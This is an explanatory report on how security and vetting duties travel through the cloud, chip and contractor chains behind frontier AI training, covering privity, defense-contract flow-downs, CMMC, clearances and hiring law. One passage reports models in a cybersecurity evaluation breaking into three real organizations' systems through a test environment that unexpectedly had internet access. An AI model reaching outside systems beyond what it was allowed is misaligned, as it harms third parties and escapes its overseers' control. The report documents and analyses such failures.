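# Vetting and security duties in the cloud and chip supply chains behind frontier AI training

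## The supply chain of a training run and how a legal duty moves along it

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, depend on other firms for chips, data centers, training data and testing. Some of those firms handle information that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would want. Others sell equipment that governments want to keep from certain buyers. Laws and contracts therefore require many of them to protect sensitive information, or to vet people, suppliers or customers before granting access or making a sale. Most of the binding rules are American and come from defense contracts, export controls and orders that exclude particular suppliers, though the European Union and some US states have added their own.

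A vetting or security rule usually binds one company, but what needs protecting may be held by another firm several contracts away. How far the duty can be passed on depends on which companies have contracts with each other, and it is more or less useful at the last company depending on what that company can observe.

### The companies and what each can reach

A training run is the long computation that gives a model its weights, the numbers it learns from data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training methods are also valuable, because a rival who learns them can skip much of the expensive trial and error.

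Few developers own all the machines they train on. AI labs routinely rent compute (computing power) from the biggest clouds, from data center operators and from smaller firms that specialize in AI chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the Wall Street Journal's figures from Anthropic's draft prospectus: $111 billion committed to Google, $110 billion to Amazon Web Services, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda. Each company has its own contract and may end up holding something Anthropic wants to keep secret. Anthropic warned investors that the major clouds also compete with it through their own models, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

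The cloud provider may not control the building either. *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*, in Financial Express, describes a deal in which Anthropic buys computing capacity from Lambda, while Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that moved into data centers, builds and runs the Texas site. Nvidia holds the lease on the site, sold Lambda the chips, and owns a stake in Lambda.

The chips in the building have their own supply chain. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD sends its design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, and the foundry necessarily learns the design. A packager assembles and tests the chips, and server makers mount them on boards and in racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the part of this chain with many components as much harder to trace, because the work is spread over Asia, the United States and countries near the data centers, such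 as Mexico. Other steps are concentrated in a few firms or places. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators (the specialized chips used for training), Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, and three cloud providers hold 63 percent of the cloud market. A regulator can therefore reach most large training runs by binding a handful of companies, but the building operators, server makers and contractors around them are far more numerous.

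Contractors see some of the most sensitive material. Mercor, a startup, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When hackers breached Mercor in 2026, the theft put its customers' training methods and personal data at risk, and Meta suspended its work with the firm, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Outside testers work with unreleased models, sometimes with reduced safeguards so that they can measure what the models can do.

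Nobody has a full map of the AI supply chain. The best public attempt is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents. The paper describes the result as a network, since one firm often holds several roles and money or services sometimes flow in loops. It acknowledges that public documents omit private deals and that its coverage is densest around the 36 model developers from which the search began. The map is therefore thinnest at the lower tiers, which a legal duty must travel farthest to reach.

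### An invented chain

In a simplified example of the supply chain, developer A rents chips from cloud provider B, which keeps them in a building run by C. Seller D designed the chips, foundry F made them, and D supplied them through server maker E. Contractor G tests A's unreleased model.

| Company | Signs contracts with | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | B, G | Weights, training methods, its users' records; government data if it works for an agency |
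| B, cloud provider | A, C, E | The machines that hold A's weights and data; A's identity, billing and usage records |
| C, building operator | B | The racks, power and cabling; the names of its tenants |
| D, chip seller | E, F | Chip designs; records of its own buyers |
| E, server maker | D, B | Finished chips before delivery; the delivery address |
| F, foundry | D | The design files for D's chips |
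| G, tester | A | The unreleased model and the test results |

A has no contract with C, whose staff can physically access the servers that hold A's weights. D has no contract with A or B, the companies that will use D's chips.

### Privity, and three ways around it

If one of C's technicians copies A's weights from B's servers, A can claim against B, and B can claim against C, but A has no contract on which to sue C. Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract privity, and under the privity rule a buyer can normally enforce a contract only against the company that signed it.

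The US government constantly faces this problem because most federal contracting happens at tiers where it has no privity, according to APTAC's *Most contracting occurs where government lacks privity*. An agency signs with a prime contractor, which hires subcontractors, which may hire their own. When a contracting officer finds a breach, the government holds only the prime contractor responsible, according to an article on JD Supra. Likewise, subcontractors usually cannot collect contract damages from the government, under a line of cases cited by the law firm Cohen Seglias that includes *United States v. Johnson Controls* (1983).

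Direct dealings between the government and a subcontractor do not create a contract between them. One Defense Department clause, on the restrictive markings that companies put on technical data, allows the contracting officer to deal directly with subcontractors at any tier, but the standard text on Law Insider states that this creates no privity of contract. A commentator on Mondaq finds that sentence baffling and advises subcontractors to bring disputes over markings in the prime contractor's name where they can.

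The usual way around privity is a flow-down, a duty in one contract that the contractor must write into its contracts with its own suppliers. In wording that the law firm Sheppard Mullin reproduces, the subcontract takes over clauses from the prime contract and provides that "Contractor" now means the subcontractor and "Contract" the subcontract. Statutes, regulations or the clauses themselves make some flow-downs mandatory. These are relatively few, according to JAMS's *A Primer on Prime Contractor-Subcontractor*, but prime contractors pass on many others by choice, because otherwise they would owe the government duties that their subcontractors do not owe them, and would bear the risk of a subcontractor's non-compliance themselves.

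The chain of security duties breaks when one company leaves the clauses out of its contract with the next. If A binds B to strict security rules and B then signs an ordinary lease with C, C has no contractual duty to follow those rules. A can still hold B responsible, but damages do not undo the copying of model weights. The buyer at the top may not learn of the gap. The government monitors the lower tiers largely through the prime contractor, by reviewing its plans, auditing it and inspecting its purchasing system, as APTAC describes. Defense contracts contain the most detailed security flow-downs.

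A legislature or regulator can also bind the lower company directly, regardless of its contracts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives precedents: airlines must verify passengers' identities, banks must keep records and check customers, and cloud providers already have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material. A direct law avoids the problem of the missing clause, but it requires a government with jurisdiction over the company, which is awkward when C's building is in another country.

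The remaining route attaches a condition to the goods, as US export controls do. The controls follow a chip abroad, so a company can break them without ever having dealt with the American seller. According to a 2026 law-firm advisory on Mondaq, data center operators who only house their tenants' servers may be liable if restricted chips or sanctioned users turn up in their facilities, even through a tenant's own tenant. Buying chips knowing that someone exported them without a required license is a violation even if the chips have already left the United States. Civil penalties run to about $370,000 per violation or twice its value, whichever is greater. The advisory recommends that operators find out which chips they house, who owns and uses them, and for what. For C, that may mean asking B about equipment in locked racks.

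### Duties toward suppliers and duties toward customers

Duties pass through the contracts between A and G in two directions. A buyer with something to protect imposes duties on the suppliers that will handle it. For example, an agency that gives A government data can bind A, A can bind B and G, and B can bind C. A seller of something dangerous or controlled has duties concerning its customers, and perhaps their customers. D may have to ask who is behind E's order, and B may have to ask who A is. The US export rule of November 2026, which concerns a chip seller's checks on a data center's customers, is of this second kind.

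"Upstream" can mean opposite directions along a supply chain. Cen and colleagues use it to mean toward the source of an input, so the foundry is upstream of the developer. Lawyers who write about government contracts, including JAMS, use it to mean toward the government, so a subcontractor is downstream of the company it supplies. The phrases "toward the supplier" and "toward the customer" avoid this confusion.

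The two directions also differ in who has a reason to cooperate. A supplier that refuses a buyer's security demands can lose the contract, but a customer who is questioned by a seller may go to a competitor who asks less. Heim and colleagues expect a similar problem between countries. They think oversight through cloud providers will hold only if many governments adopt it, because AI work can otherwise move to laxer jurisdictions. The duties also cover different things. G knows which model A has given it to protect, while B has to judge what a customer will do with rented machines, which the customer often decides after the sale.

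B is both A's supplier, with A's weights on its servers, and the customer D may need to ask about. B's promise to keep A's affairs confidential can therefore conflict with answering D's questions about A.

### What a check on a person, a supplier or a customer reveals

Vetting people means checking the identity, work history, criminal record, nationality or foreign ties of those who will get access, depending on the scheme. These checks show something about a person's past, but they are weaker against a good forgery and weaker still against events after hiring. Anthropic warned of both problems in its IPO filing, saying that someone might gain employment under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure employees to share data, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The people with access also don't always work for the developer. In April 2026, members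 of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

A supplier check covers a company's owners, security practices, certificates and sometimes its own suppliers. It can reveal a hostile owner or an obviously careless firm, but it is much less likely to catch a fault several layers down. Fortune (2026) reported that the Mercor breach came through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to connect applications to AI services. A customer could have examined Mercor's ownership and policies closely and found nothing wrong. Citing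 Bloomberg, Fortune (2026) also reported that the forum members who reached Mythos Preview guessed its location partly from knowledge of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If that account is right, a leak at one contractor helped people exploit access at another, and checking either firm alone would not have shown how the two could combine.

Supplier checks also go out of date. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organizations from test environments belonging to an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, although the earliest incidents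 dated from April. Anthropic's later IPO filing described four models reaching outside systems and attributed the open connection to an error by a testing partner, whose instructions required internet access to be off, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. By that account, G had received the duty in writing and still failed to carry it out. A single tester's mistakes can affect several developers, since incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor, according to Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026).

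In response, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had asked every organization testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet connection beyond the link to the model, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens. This duty between A and G addresses the actual fault much more directly than a questionnaire at signing would. The published practices set no terms for the partner's own suppliers, so they are not a flow-down.

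Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a buyer is, who owns it and, in stricter forms, what it intends to do. Sellers can check identity and ownership against records, though a front company can falsify them. For intended use, they mostly rely on the customer's word. A cloud provider has some independent evidence from billing and basic technical data about its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a job is a large training run and how much compute it has used. They do not think a provider can currently establish what data the customer is training on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Sales through intermediaries weaken the checks further. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic told investors its customer verification varies with how people reach its models, which may limit its ability to stop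 malicious users.

In the invented chain, C can promise to keep strangers away from the racks and can show that it has done so, but it can promise very little about what the machines are computing. B can promise more about that, and D, two sales away from A, can promise less than either. Any duty imposed on one of these companies raises the questions of whether it can pass the duty on to the next company in the chain and whether that company can see enough to comply.

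## How security duties pass down a defense contract

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has the most developed system for passing security duties from one company to the next. The duties come from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 ("clause 7012"), in the department's supplement to the general federal procurement rules. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which the department created in 2020, checks whether contractors carry them out. Both protect the government's information, so a developer's model weights can fall outside them even if they are worth billions. In December 2025, Congress told the department to write separate rules for AI systems.

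### What sets off the duty

Clause 7012 protects unclassified information for which a law or government policy requires safeguards, generally known as controlled unclassified information (CUI). *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) covers such information if the department marked it and supplied it for the contract, or if the contractor collected or produced it while doing the work. The DFARS subpart that governs use of the clause has the same title, and its examples of technical information include engineering drawings, data sets and source code, but not model weights. A model that a contractor tuned on controlled data might still qualify, for much the same reason that a report based on the data would.

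A contractor that keeps this information on its own systems must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These cover, for example, who can log in, what the system records about them, and who can physically reach the equipment. NIST has since published a third revision, but the department holds contractors to the second through a standing exception to its own rules, as ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation* explains. ND-ISAC is an industry group through which defense firms share information about threats.

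The prime contractor decides whether the information a subcontractor needs is still covered defense information, and asks the contracting officer if it can't tell. If the information is covered, the prime must include clause 7012 in the subcontract, changing only the names of the parties. The clause's flow-down paragraph requires the subcontractor to do the same with its own suppliers. Subcontracts for what the department calls operationally critical support, mostly transport and logistics for deployed forces, also need the clause, as ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* notes.

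The duty therefore passes down only with the information, so a company that never receives any has nothing to protect under clause 7012, however much damage it could do to the project in other ways.

Contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items are exempt. An off-the-shelf item is a product that a company sells in substantial quantities on the commercial market and offers to the government unmodified. This excludes much commercial work, including custom versions of commercial products and most services, and clause 7012 expressly applies to commercial subcontracts that involve covered information. A model that anyone can buy and install might qualify as off the shelf. Access to a model on the developer's servers looks more like a service, and a version tuned for one agency doesn't qualify because it has been modified.

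### What a company must report within 72 hours

A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting a covered system, or the covered information on it, must look for evidence of compromise, including which computers, accounts and data the intruder reached. It must then report the incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. If it isolates malicious software, it must send that too. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the department examine its equipment on request.

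Subcontractors report cyber incidents directly to the department, although they have no contract with it. The department assigns each report a number, which the subcontractor passes to the company above it, and so on up to the prime. The clause doesn't require a subcontractor to send the report itself up the chain, so a prime may know that an incident happened two tiers down without knowing what the intruder took.

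### CMMC levels at each tier

For years the department mostly relied on contractors to say that they met the standard. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the current version of CMMC, bars contracting officers from awarding a contract, exercising an option or extending a contract unless the company has a passing assessment result and has affirmed that it continues to comply. Contractors' results and affirmations are recorded in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS).

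CMMC also covers federal contract information, a broader and less sensitive category of non-public information that the government provides, or a contractor generates for it, under a contract. Level 1 requires 15 basic safeguards for this information, Level 2 requires the full 110 for CUI, and Level 3 adds requirements aimed at the most capable attackers. The subcontractor rule, 32 CFR 170.23 (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Application to subcontractors*), applies at every tier to companies that will process, store or transmit either type of information on their own systems.

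| What the subcontractor handles | What the prime contract requires | Subcontractor's minimum | Who assesses the subcontractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contract information only | Any level | Level 1 | The subcontractor, yearly |
| CUI | Level 2, self-assessed | Level 2, self-assessed | The subcontractor, every three years |
| CUI | Level 2, certified | Level 2, certified | An accredited outside company, every three years (suspended) |
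| CUI | Level 3 | Level 2, certified | An accredited outside company, every three years (suspended) |

Even in the full version of the program, a subcontractor to a Level 3 prime needs only Level 2 unless the department specifies more. Both companies can hold the same information, so its protection may weaken when it passes to the subcontractor.

### Why only Phase 1 is in force

The department planned to introduce CMMC in phases. Phase 1, which began in November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 was to add the outside assessors on November 10, 2026, and Phase 3 was to add the government's own assessors for Level 3. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and left Phase 1 in place, as announced in the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, a September 3 memo then directed contracting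 officers to remove requirements for third-party assessment from open solicitations and existing contracts. The pause was still in effect when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18, so Phase 1 remains in force in December 2026.

Program managers may ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2 during the suspension, according to the law firm Schwabe's alert *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Clause 7012 is unaffected, and the underlying security requirements, the 72-hour report and the flow-down all remain, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The department says it will carry out some assessments itself.

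Cost was the main reason for the pause. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, dropping the outside assessor saves about a third, and most of the expense comes from the security work and its paperwork. Contractors' comments also suggest this. *CMMC Pause*, an article by the security vendor Hive Systems that draws on Federal News Network reporting, describes internal summaries of 997 responses to the department's request for comments, in which respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needed protection. Clause 7012 had required much of this spending for years.

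A department task force has discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form, marking CUI more clearly, and giving credit for compliance with other security frameworks. As of late October, the department had adopted none of these changes.

The government's pause of CMMC Phase 2 didn't automatically stop primes from demanding certification, because a flow-down requirement that a prime has written into its subcontracts stays there until the prime removes it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) covers a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm that does CMMC assessments and so benefits from demand for them. Only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their primes had paused CMMC requirements, and 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their primes about the pause. Among primes, 23.3 percent said they were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors, while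 39.5 percent were undecided.

### What a prime can check, and what it can't see

Before awarding a subcontract, a prime must make sure that the subcontractor has a current CMMC status at the right level, according to *CMMC requirements for subcontractors*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secureframe. The prime can't look this up itself, because SPRS doesn't let one company see another's record, so it has to ask the subcontractor for its certificate or a copy of its entry. It can also ask for the security plan or negotiate a right to inspect, which the standard clauses don't provide. For a company two tiers down, the prime relies on the subcontractor in between to have asked the same questions.

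While outside certification is suspended, the prime contractor usually receives the subcontractor's self-assessment. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their self-assessment scores even as those scores reached a record high. An accurate score would still become outdated. At a September conference, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, described compliance as a check at one point in time and said it "doesn't equal security".

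A prime may also be unsure which subcontractors need the clause. According to Secureframe (2026), several industry groups told the department that it and its primes apply blanket requirements to subcontractors that will never handle CUI, because CUI is poorly marked. This costs those subcontractors money, and when every subcontract contains the clause, nobody can use it to identify which subcontractors handle sensitive information.

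### False statements about security

The False Claims Act is the government's main tool against contractors that misstate their security. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or causes someone else to submit one, is liable. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, and private whistleblowers can sue on its behalf and keep a share. Because the act covers those who cause a false claim, the government can use it against a subcontractor with which it has no contract. This is another way around privity, but it is available only after a false claim has been made.

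The largest cybersecurity settlement so far came in November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make defense and aerospace equipment, agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), the government alleged that they had stored covered information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard, and that they had not met dozens of SP 800-171 requirements, as their own consultants had told them. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one to five points. The companies would have scored -59 and 21. They had no adequate security plan, which a valid score requires, and reported neither figure.

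Their former director of security brought the case after raising his concerns internally, and will receive $2.35 million. He had also sued the companies' past and present owners and Gray Analytics, an accredited CMMC assessor that had done work for the companies, but those claims were dropped. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations covered subcontracts as well as prime contracts, and that the government did not identify a particular breach.

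Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million in a case involving 29 defense contracts and subcontracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A former Raytheon engineering director started that case. Honeywell Aerospace settled for $2,042,518 in September 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

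Whistleblowers began 11 of the 17 settlements that Arnold & Porter counts under the Justice Department's cyber-fraud initiative, and most of them had worked in security or information technology at the company. Employees can see security failures that are hidden from the prime contractor, and the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers to report them. But the sums recovered depend largely on what the government paid under the contract, and much less on what a thief could do with the information. A small testing subcontract might produce only a modest recovery even if the leaked model had cost billions to train.

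### Section 1513 and the AI systems the department buys

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) is the first part of this system written for AI. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems the department acquires, then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that companies must follow the framework.

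It covers far more of a developer's secrets than clause 7012 does, including source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms used in development, training data, and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. These are covered even if they are not government information. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified military and intelligence networks. That tier is much stricter than SP 800-171, which NIST wrote for unclassified information on ordinary company systems.

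The weak point is the definition of who must comply. A "covered entity" is one that enters into a contract or other agreement with the department, under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. The words "other agreement" are useful because the department often buys new technology through deals to which the DFARS doesn't automatically apply. But a company that hosts the model for the developer isn't covered if it has no agreement of its own with the department for that work, even though the definition includes hosting.

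Other parts of the text would support a broader rule. The framework must address theft and risks in the supply chains of AI systems, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data. It must also build on existing programs where feasible, including CMMC, which already flows down to every tier. It would be odd to extend CMMC to model weights without its subcontractor rules. But opponents of a long flow-down could cite Congress's instructions to the department to tailor the requirements narrowly and weigh them against the harm of slowing AI development.

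Congress required the department to give the congressional defense committees a status update within 180 days of enactment, by mid-June 2026. Section 1513 doesn't require the department to publish the update and sets no deadline for the contract rules. Until the department writes those rules, a developer has no section 1513 requirements to pass on.

### The limits on commercial flow-downs

However, sections 1821 and 1824 of the same act limit the clauses that the government can require prime contractors to pass down to commercial subcontractors. Much of what an AI developer buys is commercial, including rented computing power and many testing services. A section 1513 rule covering every cloud provider and contractor that handles the model would therefore have to fit within those limits or rely on an exception. The limits apply only to clauses the government requires, so a prime contractor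 can still negotiate for the same protection at its own expense.

Supporters of fewer flow-downs point to suppliers leaving the market. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026), a Reuters report, describes small aerospace and defense firms reconsidering defense work as they faced costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for auditors. At the November hearing, covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment. AI developers have a similar problem with specialist testers, which are often small. Their commercial customers don't set these requirements, so a tester might reasonably turn down the one job that comes with defense rules.

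The security argument for passing duties down to subcontractors is that a thief will target whichever company protects the information worst. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the subcommittee that her firm sends engineering drawings to specialists in processes such as heat treatment. She said that nobody can redact the drawings without removing details the specialists need, and that the supply chain may lose specialists who can't afford the security. But a heat-treatment shop with the full drawing holds the same secret as the prime contractor, so exempting the shop from the security duties would leave that secret exposed.

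Some witnesses suggested avoiding the choice by using secure online environments, where suppliers could work with sensitive information without building their own systems to store it. This seems to suit AI testing better than metalwork, since a tester can often examine a model through the developer's interface without holding the weights. It would not have stopped the Mythos Preview intruders, who reportedly used a contractor's credentials to reach the model itself, but it would have made the weights harder to take.

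### Which companies in the invented chain are caught

Suppose developer A sells its model to the department. Whether cloud provider B, building operator C and tester G then have any security duties depends mainly on what information A sends them.

| Company | A sells its standard model; no CUI | The department gives A CUI to tune the model | Section 1513, if the rules reach only "covered entities" |
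|---|---|---|---|
| B, cloud provider | Level 1 at most | Caught, under cloud-specific conditions | Only if B has its own agreement with the department to host the model |
| C, building operator | Not caught | Probably not caught directly | Not caught |
| G, tester | Not caught unless it receives federal contract information | Caught if it receives CUI | Not caught |

If A supplies its standard model and no CUI is involved, A has nothing to pass on under clause 7012. The department's prompts might count as federal contract information. If they do, A needs Level 1, and a subcontractor whose machines process them may need it too. The standard model's weights are A's own commercial property. If someone stole them from a system that held no covered information, clause 7012 wouldn't require anyone to tell the department.

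If the department gives A CUI, A needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment. B will store the data, so A must make sure B meets the federal baseline for cloud services. Security duties also pass down to G if A sends it the controlled data or test questions drawn from it. If A sends G only the tuned model, G's duties depend on whether the model itself counts as CUI, and A would be wise to ask the contracting officer before the tests begin.

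The subcontractor regulation tests whether a company processes, stores or transmits the data on its own systems. C does none of these, though its technicians can reach the racks that hold the data. SP 800-171 requires control over physical access, and A and B have to account for that wherever the machines are. In practice, B would need to write terms about locks, visitors and access logs into C's lease, and C would owe those duties only to B. If one of C's technicians walked out with a drive, clause 7012 would not require C to report it within 72 hours, and the department would learn of the theft only if B noticed it and told A.

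## Vetting the people who work for suppliers

Clause 7012 and SP 800-171 mostly concern computers, but a person with legitimate access can get around much of what they require. For classified work, the US government investigates both the supplier and its employees. For CUI, it requires the supplier to screen its own employees but leaves the method largely up to the supplier.

### Clearances for classified work

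The industrial security rules, 32 CFR part 117, apply to companies that handle classified information under a government contract or subcontract. If developer A adapts its model for a classified network and wants tester G to examine it there, G first needs a facility clearance, which is a finding about the company, not a building. G can't apply for one itself. The contracting agency or an already cleared company, such as A, has to sponsor G for a particular piece of work. A small testing firm therefore can't get cleared in advance in the hope of winning classified work.

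For Defense Department contracts, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates the company. The company must be organized under US law, have a record of integrity and get personal clearances for its senior managers. It must also disclose foreign owners, directors, debts and income. Foreign ownership doesn't always rule a company out. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to government-cleared US citizens. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps representation on the board, but the company may need a further government finding before it can access top secret material.

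G then nominates the employees who need access and must keep their number to a minimum. Each one fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. DCSA checks the answers, and government adjudicators decide. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, though a non-citizen with a rare skill can occasionally get a limited authorization. Automated checks then search criminal and financial records for as long as the person holds the clearance. G must also run an insider threat program. DCSA (2026) refers contractors to toolkits and training materials for this.

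Before A gives G anything classified, A must confirm that G's clearance is at the right level and, if G will keep the material, that G is approved to store it. A can look this up in a government database, but it can't look up G's CMMC results that way. A also gives G a written specification of the classified access the work involves. Under the rules, every subcontractor counts as a prime contractor toward its own subcontractors, so G has the same duties toward any company it hires. The government does the vetting at every tier, so no company has to rely on another's claim to have been vetted.

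The government has had problems with its own suppliers, however. In 2014 the Justice Department alleged that USIS, a contractor that did much of the federal background investigation work, had submitted at least 665,000 investigations without proper quality review. USIS and its parent gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case. USIS had also handled a 2011 reinvestigation of Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents two years later while working for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

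### Screening for CUI

SP 800-171 has only two personnel security requirements. A company must screen people before giving them access to systems that contain CUI, and it must protect those systems when someone leaves or changes jobs. NIST's commentary describes screening as assessing qualities such as integrity, judgment, loyalty and reliability. It doesn't specify which records to search, how far back to look or what should disqualify someone. A company could reasonably satisfy an assessor with a commercial criminal-record search, provided it ran the search before granting access and kept the evidence.

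Under the department's scoring method, a company loses three points out of 110 for failing to screen people and five for failing to deal with departures and transfers. The department still applies the second revision of the standard, which doesn't require companies to screen anyone again. The third revision requires rescreening but lets the organization using it define when.

CUI has no general citizenship requirement, although agencies can mark particular documents as closed to foreign nationals. If G meets the standard, A knows that G screens its staff before giving them access, but not what the screening found or whom G turned down.

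### Why a private developer can't copy the clearance system

A developer with no government contract might want vetting closer to that of the classified system for everyone who can reach its model weights. It could require screening in its contracts with B and G, but neither company could investigate as thoroughly as DCSA does. Private employers can't search intelligence files, and they generally need a specific law to authorize an FBI criminal-history check. They mostly buy reports from background-check firms, with the applicant's consent, and those reports can contain little about someone who grew up abroad. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests.

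The clearance system also lets people contest a decision. After the Supreme Court ruled in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) for an engineer who had lost his clearance and then his job, the government created hearings for contractors' employees. A private tester, by contrast, may drop someone from a project without ever telling them why.

Discrimination law further limits developers. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, most employers may not refuse to hire or dismiss a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. That group includes US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. Employers may discriminate by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A's private contract with G doesn't qualify, so a clause requiring G to hire only US citizens for A's project wouldn't protect G. Bans on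 national-origin discrimination also cover visa holders, so a rule against hiring anyone born in China is unlawful in most cases, even where a company could lawfully decline to hire visa holders in general.

Export law complicates this because it requires companies to consider nationality. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the export regulations treat that as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This "deemed export" may need a license. Chip designs and manufacturing methods are the obvious examples of controlled technology in an AI supply chain, so the rule is more likely to affect D and F than a tester who sees only a model's answers. Published information is generally exempt.

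The regulations don't count permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons, so employers can't use deemed exports as a reason to exclude them. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that it had limited a document-review project to US citizens because it misread similar rules for military technology. The department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum on export-control grounds, and dropped the case in 2025. The current government may be less eager to bring such cases, but applicants can still file their own complaints.

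As a result, the rules treat the same person differently. The last column below uses a 2025 ban on access to Defense Department cloud systems, as GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) summarizes it.

| Person working in the United States | Deemed-export license | Protected from citizenship-based refusal to hire | Access to Defense Department cloud systems |
|---|---|---|---|
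| US citizen born in China | Not needed | Yes | Allowed |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residency | Not needed | Usually | Barred |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | May be needed | No | Barred |
| Canadian citizen born in China, on a work visa | Depends on the rules for Canada | No | Allowed |

None of these categories measures whether a person is trustworthy, so a developer that follows all the rules still has to decide whom to trust with its weights.

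### Microsoft's engineers in China

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, including systems that held sensitive unclassified data. The department's rules limited access to that data to US citizens and permanent residents who had passed background checks. Microsoft had vetted everyone with official access, but the engineers in China, whom it had not vetted in the same way, did the skilled work. Section 1692 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which created the cloud ban, followed this case.

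Microsoft's solution was the "digital escort", a US citizen with a clearance who entered commands on instructions from an engineer in China. The engineer worked out what the system needed. Some escorts worked for a contractor, Insight Global. Formally, only vetted Americans had access. Microsoft said the arrangement followed the government's requirements and that it had disclosed the escort model. A security plan that ProPublica later examined mentioned escorted access but not China.

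Many escorts knew much less about the software than the engineers they were supposed to supervise. ProPublica found an escort job advertised from $18 an hour, and one escort said they had no real way of telling whether a command was malicious. ProPublica did not report that anyone had stolen data this way.

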